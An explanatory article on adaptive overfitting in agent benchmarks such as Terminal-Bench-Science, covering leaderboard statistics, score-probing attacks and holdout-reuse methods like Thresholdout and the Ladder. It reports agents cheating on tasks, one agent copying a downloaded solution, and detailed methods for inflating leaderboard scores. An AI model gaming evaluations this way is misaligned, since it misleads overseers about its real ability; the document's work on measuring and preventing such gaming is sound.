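# Adaptive overfitting in community-built agent benchmarks

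## Agent benchmarks, their contributors and what overfitting to them means

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks used to measure how well AI agents do some kind of work, such as repairing software or analysing laboratory data. An *agent* is a language model together with the software that lets it take many steps and use tools to finish a task. The *scaffold* is everything in the agent except the model: prompts, tools, a control loop, retries and memory. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are scaffolds. A published score therefore applies to one model in one scaffold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks and treated model, scaffold and benchmark as separate factors, because changing the scaffold can dramatically alter both accuracy and cost.

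In a *community-built* benchmark, outside contributors working in the open supply most of the tasks, fixes or submissions. Developers run their agents on the tasks for months or years and adjust the agents based on the scores. *Adaptive overfitting* is the gap between measured and true performance that arises because someone chose or changed a system in response to earlier scores on the same tasks. It can happen without cheating, because a developer who keeps the changes that raise the score will keep some that raised it only by luck on those tasks.

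### From a contributed task to a published score

Terminal-Bench is a family of community-built benchmarks in which agents do tasks on the command line. Stanford University and the Laude Institute, which funds computing research, host it. In 2026 its organisers added a science branch, Terminal-Bench-Science.

The Terminal-Bench team asked practising scientists to contribute computational workflows from their own research. Each workflow had to end in output that a program could check, and the team wanted the tasks to be hard enough that the best models would complete only 10–20% of them at release. A contributor first posts a public proposal, which an automated judge screens and an expert in the field approves or rejects. The contributor then builds the task and submits it as a pull request (a proposed change to a public code repository). By the first release, in August 2026, the team had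 received 920 proposals and approved 464. Contributors had opened 386 pull requests, and the benchmark included 70 tasks.

Much of that attrition happens in review. Specialists judge whether the science is sound and realistic, and engineers check how the task is built. Snorkel AI, which supports the project with grants, also describes three kinds of trial run on its page *Terminal-Bench-Science*. One uses a strong current agent. Another runs the contributor's own solution, which must pass for the task to count as solvable. In the third, an agent tries to pass by cheating, and if it succeeds, the task needs fixing.

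A finished task is a folder of files. Terminal-Bench tasks run on software called Harbor, whose *Task Structure* documentation lists a written instruction, a definition of the environment, a test script and an optional reference solution. The environment is usually a container, a sealed-off virtual computer with the files and programs the task needs. During a run, the scaffold passes the instruction to the model, and the model issues commands and reads their output until it finishes or time runs out. Harbor then runs the test script, called the *grader*, which writes a number to a reward file, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. In Terminal-Bench-Science, the grader runs in a separate environment from the agent's, which makes tampering harder.

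The leaderboard averages these ones and zeros. The team ran each agent three times on each of the 70 tasks, for a total of 210 runs per agent. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code came first with 63 successes, a score of 30.0%. A later version of the leaderboard, on Snorkel AI's page, lists 17 agents, led by GPT-6 Astra in Codex with 68.1%.

Since the tasks are public, a developer can also score unpublished versions of an agent as often as money allows. A full run cost roughly $380 to $14,200 for the 17 agents on the list. Many more evaluations can therefore precede a published score than the leaderboard shows. For example, *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) used Terminal-Bench 2.0 as its main benchmark for comparing successive versions of its models. The organisers of Terminal-Bench-Science want developers to respond to the scores, and their call describes a cycle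 in which scientists contribute workflows and "frontier labs optimize against them".

### Population score, sample score and standard error

Nobody cares about these 70 tasks for their own sake. They stand for a much larger supply of tasks of the same kind, and the usual theory treats them as *n* independent random draws from that supply. The *population score* of an agent, written *p*, is the success rate it would have on an unlimited supply. The *sample score* is its success rate on the *n* tasks in the benchmark. With one run per task, the *standard error*, which measures how far the sample score typically falls from *p* through chance alone, is

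√( p(1 − p) / n ).

For an agent with a population score of 30% and a benchmark of 70 tasks, this comes to 5.5 percentage points.

Repeated runs on the same tasks reduce the standard error less than the same number of runs on new tasks would. If an agent had the same 30% chance on every task, three runs on each of 70 tasks would count as 210 independent trials, and the standard error would fall to 3.2 points. If it always solved some tasks and always failed the rest, the second and third runs would add no information and the standard error would stay at 5.5 points. Real agents fall somewhere between. Snorkel AI's margin of ±3.2 for Claude Opus 5 matches the first, most optimistic case. For a sister benchmark of 66 tasks, Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* describes the margin as reflecting run-to-run variance, which leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. The top agent there scores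 64.8% ± 3.1, but a standard error calculated by task could be as high as 5.9 points.

### The guarantee for agents fixed in advance

A leaderboard compares many agents on one set of tasks, so a reader wants a margin that holds for all of them at once. Two standard results supply it. Hoeffding's inequality states that, for one agent fixed before anyone looks at its results, the probability that sample and population scores differ by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). The union bound states that the probability of at least one failure among *k* agents is at most the sum of the *k* separate probabilities, here 2k·exp(−2nε²). Setting this sum to 0.05 and solving for ε gives the guarantee: with 95% confidence, every one of the *k* sample scores lies within

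ε = √( ln(2k / 0.05) / (2n) )

of its population score. The agents need not be independent of each other. They may share a model or differ by one line in a prompt.

With 500 tasks, the margin is 6.1 points for one agent, 9.1 for 100 and 11.4 for 10,000. It grows slowly because the number of agents, *k*, appears only inside a logarithm. The number of tasks matters far more. Agent benchmarks tend to have few tasks, because each one takes an expert days of work and each run costs money. The margin is 21.6 points for the 17 agents and 70 tasks of Terminal-Bench-Science, and 22.0 for the 142 published submissions that Snorkel AI counts on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. These are worst-case margins, and we would expect smaller errors in practice. They also assume that the tasks were drawn at random, but reviewers chose them partly because they were hard for particular models.

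The argument fails when it applies Hoeffding's inequality, which requires an average of independent terms. If a developer submits one agent, sees its score and builds a second agent accordingly, the second agent depends on that score and therefore on every task in the set. If one task had been different, the developer might have built a different agent, with different results on all the other tasks. The second agent's *n* results are therefore not independent draws centred on its population score. *Sequential Nature of Recommender Systems Disrupts the Evaluation Process* (2022) places the failure at this step, and Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, likewise attributes it to the loss of independence between model and test data.

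Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, wrote the dependence as a formula:

f_t = A(f_1, R_1, …, f_{t−1}, R_{t−1}).

Here f_t is the submission in round t, R_t is the score the organiser reports for it, and A is whatever method the developer uses to produce the next submission from past submissions and scores. The union bound still holds, but it has to count more than *k* agents. Different early scores would have led the developer to different later agents, so a valid bound has to cover all the agents the developer might have submitted.

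Choosing the best of several agents that were all fixed beforehand is a milder case. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, shows only the best-scoring scaffold for each model on its Terminal-Bench model pages. This biases the displayed score upward, because luck tends to contribute to the top score. If nobody had tuned the scaffolds on the benchmark, the guarantee would still limit the error in that score, since it holds for all *k* agents together, including the best one. The guarantee no longer applies if the scaffolds were tuned on the benchmark, though their scores may still be accurate.

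### Five sources of error

Adaptive overfitting is only one reason for a published score to differ from what a reader takes it to mean.

*Sampling noise* is the chance variation in a score that comes from which tasks are in the set and how each run goes. On the eight Earth science tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, Claude Opus 5 scored 45.8% and the newer Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37.5%, a difference of two runs out of 24. Fable 5.1 leads by ten points on the benchmark as a whole.

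*Adaptive overfitting* could arise in the set-up used in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), where AI systems improve a terminal agent by trial and error. They see results on 36 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and the starting agent solves 21 of those. If a revised prompt solved two more by luck, the score on those 36 tasks would rise by 5.6 points and the revision would be kept, even though the population score had not changed. The experimenters kept the other 53 tasks out of the loop to detect gains of this kind, which would not appear there.

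*Contamination* occurs when an agent is exposed to test tasks or their answers, during training or testing. The Terminal-Bench team found that the company OpenBlock had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent. The team removed the entry, and the company apologised. Another agent, ForgeCode, downloaded a solution from the internet in several runs and copied it into its own instruction file. The team changed those runs' scores to zero. By contrast, a developer who has seen only the total score, and no answers, can still produce an overfitted agent.

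*Task and grader faults* often lower scores instead. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Some depended on outside software that had since changed, some allowed too little time or computing power for a valid solution to finish, and others had instructions that did not match the tests. An agent could do such a task properly and still fail. If a grader is too lenient, an agent can pass without doing the task properly.

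The last source is a *mismatch* between the tasks and the work they are meant to represent. Terminal-Bench-Science leaves out hypothesis generation and literature review, which a test script cannot easily check, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of ability in those parts of research. *TerminalWorld* (2026) argues more broadly that tasks in terminal benchmarks often differ from developers' daily work. A mismatch can also hide harm. In the flight-booking tasks that Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran for their leaderboard, some agents paid with the wrong credit card, the kind of action that evaluations rarely detect or penalise.

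### What a hidden test set can fix

An obvious response is to use a *holdout*, a set of tasks or data that organisers withhold from development and use only to score finished systems. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Agents That Matter* that many agent benchmarks had an inadequate holdout or none. Exceptions include Terminal-Bench Pro, for which Alibaba maintains both a public and a private set. Hiding the tasks addresses only some of the five errors.

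| Source of error | Effect of hiding the tasks | Remedy aimed at the source |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | None, or worse if the hidden set is smaller | More tasks and more runs |
| Adaptive overfitting | Prevents it for a single final score, but not under repeated scoring | Less feedback, or fresh tasks |
| Contamination | Prevents most of it while the secret holds | Secrecy and inspection of run logs |
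| Task and grader faults | None, and outsiders find fewer of them | Review and repair |
| Mismatch with real work | None | Different tasks, or trials in real use |

A holdout can make scores noisier because its tasks usually have to be taken from another set. At a score of 50%, the standard error across tasks is 5.3 points on all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 6.9 points on a holdout of 53. Secrecy also makes faulty tasks harder to repair, because users cannot report faults in tasks they never see. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team fixed 19 tasks after users reported problems or the team's own runs exposed them.

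Keeping a test secret does not prevent adaptive overfitting if the organiser keeps giving submitters feedback. *Feedback* is everything a submitter learns from an evaluation, whether a score, a rank, per-task results or full logs, and each piece carries some information about the hidden tasks. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, withholds the correct answers to its test data but shows participants their scores on one part of the data during the competition. It computes the final ranking on another part, for which participants see no scores until the competition ends. Blum and Hardt noted that many posts on Kaggle's forums complained of public scores that were inflated compared with the final ones.

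How much adaptive overfitting occurs with agents has to be measured, because the mathematics removes a guarantee but provides no estimate. On a capability test, tuning to the score should make agents look more capable than they are. On a safety test, it can make a system look either safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on what a high score means and which result the developer wanted. The rest of the inquiry examines how large the adaptive part is, which way it biases claims about capability and safety, and which evaluation rules could keep it small while preserving the openness that volunteers and their repairs depend on.

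## How repeated scoring on the same tasks inflates results

Luck inflates the top score on a leaderboard even when nobody has tuned anything. Suppose twenty agents all have a population score of 50% and each runs once on 100 tasks, so every sample score has a standard error of 5 points. If the agents' errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of the twenty scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the winner should score about 59%, or 9 points too high. With 500 tasks, the standard error falls to 2.2 points and the excess to about 4.

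The excess grows slowly with the number of agents. For *k* equally capable agents, it is at most √(2 ln *k*) standard errors, and in practice about 2.5 for 100 agents and 3.2 for 1,000. These errors are well below the guaranteed limit for agents fixed in advance, which is 18 points for twenty agents and 100 tasks.

### Related agents inflate the top score less

Agents on a leaderboard rarely err independently, because many share a model and most fail the same hard tasks. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) separate the error that related variants share from the error specific to each variant. If ρ is the correlation between the variants' scores, the standard error of the specific part is √(1 − ρ) times the whole standard error. The shared part raises or lowers every score together and doesn't affect which variant wins, so the expected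 excess is also multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

For agents that solve half the tasks, the correlation ρ equals 1 − 2*d*, where *d* is the share of tasks on which two agents get different results. If any two of 20 versions of one agent differ on 10 of 100 tasks, their correlation is 0.8, and the expected excess falls from 9 points to about 4.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a real case of such selection. Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, before launching Llama 4. In a simulation, a company's best score kept rising as it tested more variants, up to 50. Some of that rise would reflect real differences in skill among the simulated variants. Yang and Chen calculated that a company with 27 related variants needs the same winning margin over a rival as one with 5 to 19 independent variants, depending on how closely the 27 are related.

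That correlation is easy to overestimate. In one family of models, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 when they pooled all the questions from two tests, but only 0.46 for the average of the two test scores, the number used for ranking. The average gave both tests equal weight, so the smaller test, with 1,319 questions against 14,042, accounted for 91% of the random variation. The model variants also agreed much less on that test. The correlation rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated whole subjects in the larger test, rather than single questions, as the unit of random sampling.

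Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the inflation on real leaderboards, including SWE-bench Verified, where 173 agents had attempted 500 software engineering tasks. They drew 268 of those tasks at random, with repeats allowed, ranked all the agents again, and measured how far the new winner's score exceeded its score on all 500. They did this 5,000 times and rescaled the average excess to 500 tasks. Each draw keeps all the agents' results on a task together, so the method accounts for correlation between them.

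The two agents tied for first place scored 79.2%, with an estimated inflation of 0.9 points. The inflation would have been about 3 points if the 13 agents in the leading group had been equally good and had erred independently. Still, 0.9 points is large compared with the differences people report. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Xu and colleagues assume a fixed pool of agents, so any error from tuning is additional.

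### The boosting attack

A submitter who uses past scores to build the next submission can climb much faster. Blum and Hardt show this with an attack on a competition in which participants guess *n* hidden yes-or-no labels:

1. Submit *k* lists of random guesses.
2. Read the score of each list.
3. Keep the lists that got at least half the labels right.
4. Build a final list by taking, for each label, the majority vote of the lists kept.

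The final list scores well above 50% even though the attacker never looks at the data. A random list of *n* labels has an expected score of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 0.5/√*n*. Lists in the better half score an average of 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so each of them matches any given label with probability 1/2 + 0.4/√*n*.

That advantage is tiny, but the vote adds it up. About *k*/2 lists vote on each label, and the correct answer gets on average 0.2*k*/√*n* votes more than half. The number of correct votes has a standard deviation of about 0.35√*k*. The lead grows in proportion to *k* and the noise only in proportion to √*k*, so the lead measured in standard deviations is 0.56√(*k*/*n*). The majority is right with probability

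Φ( 0.56 √(k/n) ) ≈ 1/2 + 0.225 √(k/n),

where Φ is the normal distribution function and the approximation holds while *k* is well below *n*.

Picking the best of *k* lists gives a bias that grows only as √(ln *k* / *n*), where *n* is the number of labels. With 4,000 labels and 400 random lists, the best single list would score about 52% and the majority vote 57%. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, using 4,000 of them for the leaderboard. The leaderboard score became strongly biased, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance.

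### The same attack with two agents

Random guessing doesn't work on most agent tasks, because a random program will not pass the tests. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, found a milder form of this limit in classification. If each of *n* test items has *m* equally likely answers, an attacker who sees the scores of *k* submissions, where *k* is small, can bias the result by at most √(*k*/(*mn*)), up to a logarithmic factor. They partly got around this limit by starting with a good image classifier and choosing only among its top guesses for each image. Their best attack used 5,000 submissions to raise the score by about 3 points on ImageNet, a test of 50,000 images with 1,000 possible labels.

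An attacker on an agent benchmark can start from two working agents. Suppose each solves 250 of 500 tasks, and their results differ on 100 tasks, with each agent right on 50 of those. The attacker submits 100 combined agents, each with a random rule that decides which of the two agents to run on each task. The organiser reports only total scores.

A random rule picks the right agent on 50 of the disputed tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The better half of the rules average 50 + 0.8 × 5 = 54. These rules, about 50 in all, vote on each disputed task, and each is right with probability 0.54. On average, 27 votes are correct, 2 more than half, with a standard deviation of 3.54. That lead is 0.56 standard deviations, so the majority is right with probability Φ(0.56) = 0.71.

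The majority rule therefore picks the right agent on about 71 of the 100 tasks. It solves 21 more tasks than either agent alone, a gain of about 4 points. On new tasks, the rule does no better than choosing between two equal agents by coin toss, so the population score is still 50%.

| Random rules submitted | False gain from the best single rule | False gain from the majority of the better half |
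|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.9 points | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.3 points |
| 400 | 3.0 points | 7.4 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 points | 9.3 points |

No rule could gain more than 10 points. The attacker does not need to know which tasks are in dispute, because the choice of agent does not affect the results on the others. The attacker does not need to have read the tasks either, because the scaffold can compute a random-looking but repeatable choice from the text of each instruction.

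The calculation assumes that each agent always gets the same result on the same task. Run-to-run variation weakens the attack. If another 100 tasks were solved or failed at random in each run, the majority rule would be right on about 66 disputed tasks and gain 3 points. The attack is unnecessary on a benchmark with public tasks and graders, because one run of each agent shows which agents solve each task, and a lookup table then gains the full 10 points.

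### How many adaptive scores a test set can support

A guarantee has to cover every agent that an adaptive developer might have built. Feldman and colleagues bound the number of these agents by counting possible sequences of scores. A total score on *n* tasks has *n* + 1 possible values, so *k* scores can form at most (*n* + 1)^*k* sequences, and each sequence leads a given developer to one next agent. A union bound over that many agents gives a margin of about √(*k* ln *n* / *n*), compared with √(ln *k* / *n*) for *k* agents fixed in advance. On 500 tasks, the guaranteed margin is 36 points after 20 adaptive scores and 8 points for 20 agents fixed in advance. The boosting attack comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit, so an organiser who reports plain scores cannot offer a much better guarantee.

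An organiser could report something other than the plain score, such as a score with noise added. Theorists have studied how many questions such methods can answer accurately. In their model, answering a question means using *n* data points to estimate, to within a small constant error, what share of the whole population has some property. An agent's success rate is one such share. If all the questions are fixed in advance, the number that plain averages can answer grows exponentially with *n*. If each question may depend on earlier answers, the best efficient methods can answer about *n*².

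Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no efficient method can stay accurate for many more than *n*³ adaptive questions. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to the order of *n*², which matches what efficient methods achieve. Both proofs make the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

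The proofs construct a questioner who works out which data points the method holds. The questioner uses a fingerprinting code, a tool film distributors could use to trace pirates. Every customer gets a differently marked copy, and the marks in a pirated copy identify someone who supplied it. Here the data points correspond to the customers, and the method's answers correspond to the pirated copy. After identifying a point, the questioner leaves it out of later questions. Eventually the method has almost no useful data left, and its answers become wrong.

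The proof uses encryption so that the method can't learn anything from the wording of the questions. Hardt and Ullman need no cryptography for methods whose answers depend only on the sample, such as a plain average. Steinke and Ullman also showed that even unlimited computing power does not help when each data point takes about *n*² bits to describe.

For 500 tasks *n*² is 250,000, and for 70 tasks it is 4,900. Neither is a safe number of questions to ask, because the theorems describe how the limit grows but leave the constants open, and plain scores fail much sooner, once *k* approaches *n*. The theorems also concern the worst case, in which a questioner knows the population and designs questions to expose the sample. Blum and Hardt avoid the limit by offering a weaker guarantee. Their Ladder method keeps only the best score so far accurate, and in their simulation the boosting attack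 gained little against it.

### Rounding, and what a score reveals about single answers

Publishing scores to fewer decimals is a weak defence against the boosting attack, which needs only a rough idea of which lists are better than average. Blum and Hardt proved that the attack still works when every reported score is off by as much as 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of labels. With 4,000 labels, that is 1.6 points. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimals, which stays below the threshold for any test of up to 10 billion labels. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, the threshold is 4.5 points. Rounding that coarsely would hide most real progress, since the median new record on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 was a rise of 0.8 points. Rounding percentages to one decimal hides nothing, because every score on 500 tasks is a multiple of 0.2 points.

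Some scores directly reveal the correct answers to individual items. Many competitions ask participants to give a probability for each possible answer, then score them by *log-loss*, the average of −ln(probability given to the correct answer). Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, gives an example with two items that each have three possible answers. A participant gives the first two answers probabilities of e⁻² and e⁻¹ on item 1, and e⁻⁸ and e⁻⁴ on item 2. If the reported loss is 3, the correct answers must be the first on item 1 and the second on item 2, since (2 + 4)/2 = 3 and no other combination gives that loss.

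Whitehill applied the idea to a Kaggle competition on cervical cancer screening with 512 test images and three categories. He chose probabilities for up to six images at a time so that each of the 729 possible combinations of answers would produce a noticeably different score. With fewer than 100 submissions he recovered all 512 answers, reached a loss of 0.00000 and ranked fourth of 848, without training a classifier or downloading the images. He fell to 225th in the final ranking, which used a larger test set.

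Rounding the scores weakens this attack. In a simulation where the score covered an unknown quarter of the test items, Whitehill recovered 93.6% of the answers from scores with five decimal places, 59.4% with three and 38.8% with one. Guessing would give 33.3%.

A count of passed tasks carries less information than a log-loss, but it can still reveal individual results. A submitter can make an agent fail one task on purpose and see whether the total drops by one. Changing many answers at once takes fewer submissions. Feldman and colleagues cite a 1963 result by Erdős and Rényi that about *n*/log *n* well-chosen submissions are enough to recover all *n* yes-or-no answers from their totals. Publishing other columns, such as cost, gives an attacker more information.

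### Ordinary tuning

Honest work can inflate scores in the same way. A post on a Google blog describes Freedman's paradox, in which an analyst who selects promising variables from a data set and then tests them on the same data is likely to find a significant relationship even when the data are pure noise. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) notes that a simple adaptive strategy for overfitting a test set closely resembles the common machine-learning practice of combining the models that scored best.

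Suppose a developer's agent solves half of 500 tasks, and each new prompt flips the result on ten random tasks without changing the agent's general ability. The net change in score has a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2 tasks. If the developer keeps a prompt only when it raises the score, the expected gain is about 0.4 × 3.2 = 1.3 tasks per attempt at first, and the total gain after 20 attempts is about 4 percentage points, or 20 tasks. The boosting attack would gain about as much from 20 submissions if all 500 tasks were in dispute.

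Real tuning usually inflates scores more slowly. Suppose chance decides the outcome of 100 of the tasks afresh in every run, and the developer compares one new run of each version. Much of each apparent gain is then noise that disappears when the agent runs again, and the lasting false gain after 20 attempts falls to a little under 2 points. Inflation is also slower because developers aim for changes that help in general, and because related versions of an agent tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Feldman and colleagues add that a well-meaning practitioner is unlikely to carry out an effective attack by accident on a test with many possible answers, because such attacks take considerable sophistication.

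Overfitting also depends on the rule for accepting changes. Blum and Hardt point out that analysts who use the test only to check whether a new version scores well above the previous best are in effect following the Ladder, and should overfit little. The developer in the example instead keeps every prompt that solves even one more task.

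## Methods that let a hidden test set be reused

A hidden test set becomes less reliable as its owner releases information about it. If an organiser scored a million agents on 500 hidden tasks and told nobody the results, the tasks would still give an unbiased score for the next agent. Methods for reusing a hidden test set therefore limit how much each evaluation reveals while still giving developers useful feedback.

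### Short answers and private answers

One approach is to keep the answers short. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, call this a bound on description length. It extends the earlier count of score sequences to answers of any kind. If everything a developer has learned from the test set fits into *b* bits, there are at most 2^*b* possible messages and as many next agents, which gives, with 95% confidence, a margin of

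√( (b ln 2 + ln 40) / (2n) )

on *n* tasks. With 500 tasks, the margin is 6.1 points if the developer has learned nothing, 10.3 after 10 bits, 19.6 after 50 and 27.0 after 100. A plain total score on 500 tasks carries up to 9 bits, so 11 or 12 scores are enough to reach 100. The developer's skill makes no difference, because the bound counts only messages.

Another approach is to add random noise so that no answer depends much on any single task. A randomised method is *ε-differentially private* if replacing one data point changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. Computer scientists introduced this definition to protect people whose records are in a database. In a benchmark, each task is a data point. Part of an overfitted agent's score comes from the particular tasks in the set. A developer cannot fit an agent to those tasks if the answers would have been almost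 equally likely with other tasks.

On a test set of 500 tasks, one task can change the total score by at most 0.2 points. If the organiser adds Laplace noise (random error with a sharp peak at zero) at a scale of 2 points, the reported score is 0.1-differentially private. By a theorem of Dwork and colleagues, an agent that a developer builds from this one noisy score has at most a 2% chance of scoring 10 or more points above its population score, however the developer uses the noisy score.

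However, the values of ε add up across scores. To release twenty noisy scores and keep the total at 0.1, the organiser would have to add noise at a scale of 40 points to each. If the organiser accepts a small probability of failure, a tighter calculation shows that the noise need only grow roughly with the square root of the number of scores. Even so, with a few hundred tasks, the noise would be too large for the organiser to answer every question this way.

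Limiting the length of an answer doesn't make it differentially private, and a differentially private answer can be any length. For example, the answer to "did the agent solve task 17?" is only one bit long, but it fully reveals the agent's result on that task.

### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues designed a method called *Thresholdout* that saves noisy answers for the cases where the developer needs them. It uses a training set, which the developer can study freely, and a holdout. On an agent benchmark, these would be public tasks and hidden tasks of the same kind. The organiser chooses a threshold *T*, such as 4 points, and a budget *B*, and then does the following:

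1. Add random noise to *T* to get a noisy threshold.
2. When a submission arrives, refuse to answer if nothing is left of the budget.
3. Compute the submission's score on the training set and on the holdout, and take the difference.
4. Add fresh noise to the noisy threshold. If the difference is below it, report the training score.
5. If the difference is above it, report the holdout score plus noise, reduce *B* by one, and draw a new noisy threshold.

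Suppose an agent solves 62% of the public tasks and 60% of the hidden ones. Thresholdout returns 62%, which the developer already knew, so they learn only that the two scores are close. If another agent solves 70% of the public tasks and 59% of the hidden ones, Thresholdout returns a score near 59% and uses up one unit of the budget. The noise in the threshold stops a developer from finding the exact hidden score by submitting agents whose gap between the two scores gets closer and closer to the threshold.

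The guarantee covers *m* submissions, each of which may depend on all earlier answers. With high probability, every answer is within τ of the population score, until *B* submissions have had training scores more than τ/2 away from their population scores. The holdout must have a size of the order of

(ln m / τ²) × min( B, √B ),

leaving out some smaller logarithmic factors. The first part is what *m* submissions fixed in advance would need anyway, and the second is the price of adaptivity. The number of submissions can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of overfitted ones grows more slowly than its square.

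Dwork and colleagues tested the method on pure noise, in a version of Freedman's paradox. They generated 10,000 training points and 10,000 holdout points, each with 10,000 random variables and a random yes-or-no label. Their simulated analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. The analyst then chose those with the strongest training correlations and combined them by vote to predict the label. With 500 variables, the classifier scored over 63% on the holdout, but its true accuracy was 50%.

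The size of this error follows from the selection rule. About 5% of the 10,000 variables, or 500, pass the filter by chance. On the holdout, their average correlation with the label is about 1.5 standard deviations, or 0.015. The sum of their 500 votes therefore favours the correct label by 7.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 22.4, so the classifier is right with probability Φ(0.34), or 63%. Cross-validation would not have helped, because it would also use the same data to choose the variables and to test the classifier.

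When the same analyst accessed the holdout through Thresholdout, the classifier no longer overfitted the holdout, and the reported accuracy was correct to within the 4-point threshold. In a second experiment, where 20 of the variables had a weak but real link to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

The proof's guarantee requires far more data than the experiment used. With 1,000 submissions and a 5% chance of failure, it requires about 17,000 × *B*/τ² holdout tasks. For an error τ of 10 points and a budget *B* of one overfitted submission, that is 1.7 million tasks, so 500 tasks give no guarantee. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the proof's constants for direct use, and they set the noise lower in their experiment. Thresholdout also suits agent benchmarks poorly because developers tune their agents on the public tasks. Large differences between public and hidden scores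 may therefore be common, and each one uses up some of the budget.

### Methods that answer only yes or no

The same researchers also described *SparseValidate*, which answers any yes-or-no question about the holdout, such as whether a score there falls well below the training score. The organiser limits both the total number of questions, *m*, and the number of "yes" answers, *B*. A sequence with few "yes" answers has a short description because there are at most about *m*^*B* such sequences. For example, 1,000 questions with at most three "yes" answers allow at most about a billion sequences, compared with 2^1000 without the limit on "yes" answers. A developer who gets a "yes" learns that something is wrong but doesn't receive a corrected score.

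*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) describes a method for scientists who want to confirm a few true hypotheses. A scientist proposes hypotheses one at a time, learns only whether each one passes a test on the holdout, and stops after *k* have passed. If a false hypothesis would pass a single test with probability at most *p*, the chance of confirming any false hypothesis among *s* attempts is at most *s*^*k* × *p*. Failed attempts add to *s* but don't count toward *k*, whereas in Thresholdout a scientist whose ideas mostly overfit would soon run out of budget.

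An organiser could use the Generic Holdout to check whether any agent has a population score above a required level. With 500 hidden tasks, 1,000 attempts and a 5% chance of error, an agent would have to score 10 points above that level to pass if the test stops after one success, or 15 points above if it stops after three. This method could suit a decision about whether to deploy an agent, but it doesn't provide the scores people expect from a leaderboard.

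### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to keep a leaderboard's best score accurate, rather than every submission's score. They measure accuracy by *leaderboard error*, the largest difference, over time, between the published best score and the population score of the best submission so far. The organiser chooses a step size η. If a new submission beats the published best score by more than η, the organiser publishes its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise the published score stays the same.

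If the step size is 5 points and the published best is 60%, a submission that scores 63% leaves the published best unchanged, and its developer sees only 60%. A submission that scores 66% raises the published best to 65%. To rank several teams, the organiser can run a separate Ladder for each team or for each place in the ranking. The second option is more cautious because it doesn't rely on each competitor having only one account.

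In their proof, Blum and Hardt count the possible transcripts, which are the sequences of published scores that a developer might see. The score rises by at least about the step size η each time, so it can rise at most about 1/η times. A list of the rounds in which it rose and the new values describes the whole transcript. With 1,000 submissions and a step size of 10 points, this list takes about 180 bits, compared with about 9,000 bits for 1,000 plain scores on 500 tasks. A union bound over the agents that these transcripts could lead to then gives a margin of about √(log(*kn*)/(η*n*)), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of tasks.

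The step size itself adds an error of about η. A small step allows many rises and therefore many transcripts, while a large step makes the leaderboard coarse. The two errors balance when η is of the order of

( log(kn) / n )^(1/3),

which is also the order of the leaderboard error. The number of submissions appears only inside the logarithm, but the cube root is costly. To halve the error, the organiser needs about eight times as many tasks, rather than the four times that ordinary sampling error requires.

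With *k* submissions and *n* tasks, no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log *k* / *n*), even if all the submissions are fixed in advance. If one of *k* agents is slightly better than the rest, a sufficiently accurate leaderboard would be enough to identify it, and any method needs a minimum number of tasks to do that. Blum and Hardt left open the gap between this limit and the cube root.

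### Choosing the margin with a paired test

Blum and Hardt also offer a parameter-free version for organisers who don't know in advance which step size to choose. It compares each new submission with the current best one, task by task, and publishes the new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference, which corresponds roughly to a significance level of 0.15.

Suppose each task is scored pass or fail, and two agents get different results on *d* tasks. The rule then requires the new agent to solve about √*d* more tasks than the old one. With *d* = 40, the new agent must solve at least 24 of those 40 tasks, compared with 16 for the old one, for a net gain of 8. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, that is 1.6 points, twice the median rise in the SWE-bench Verified record in 2025. Blum and Hardt call the test a heuristic. It assumes that the new submission does not depend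 on earlier scores, and it does not correct for the number of submissions.

They tried this version against the boosting attack, using 4,000 labels for the leaderboard. Since the Ladder gives no new information about submissions that fail to set a record, they had the attacker combine only the random guesses that set one. The final score was no more inflated than the luckiest of *k* random guesses would be expected to be. Each record makes the next one less likely, so an attacker gets only about log *k* useful answers from *k* guesses.

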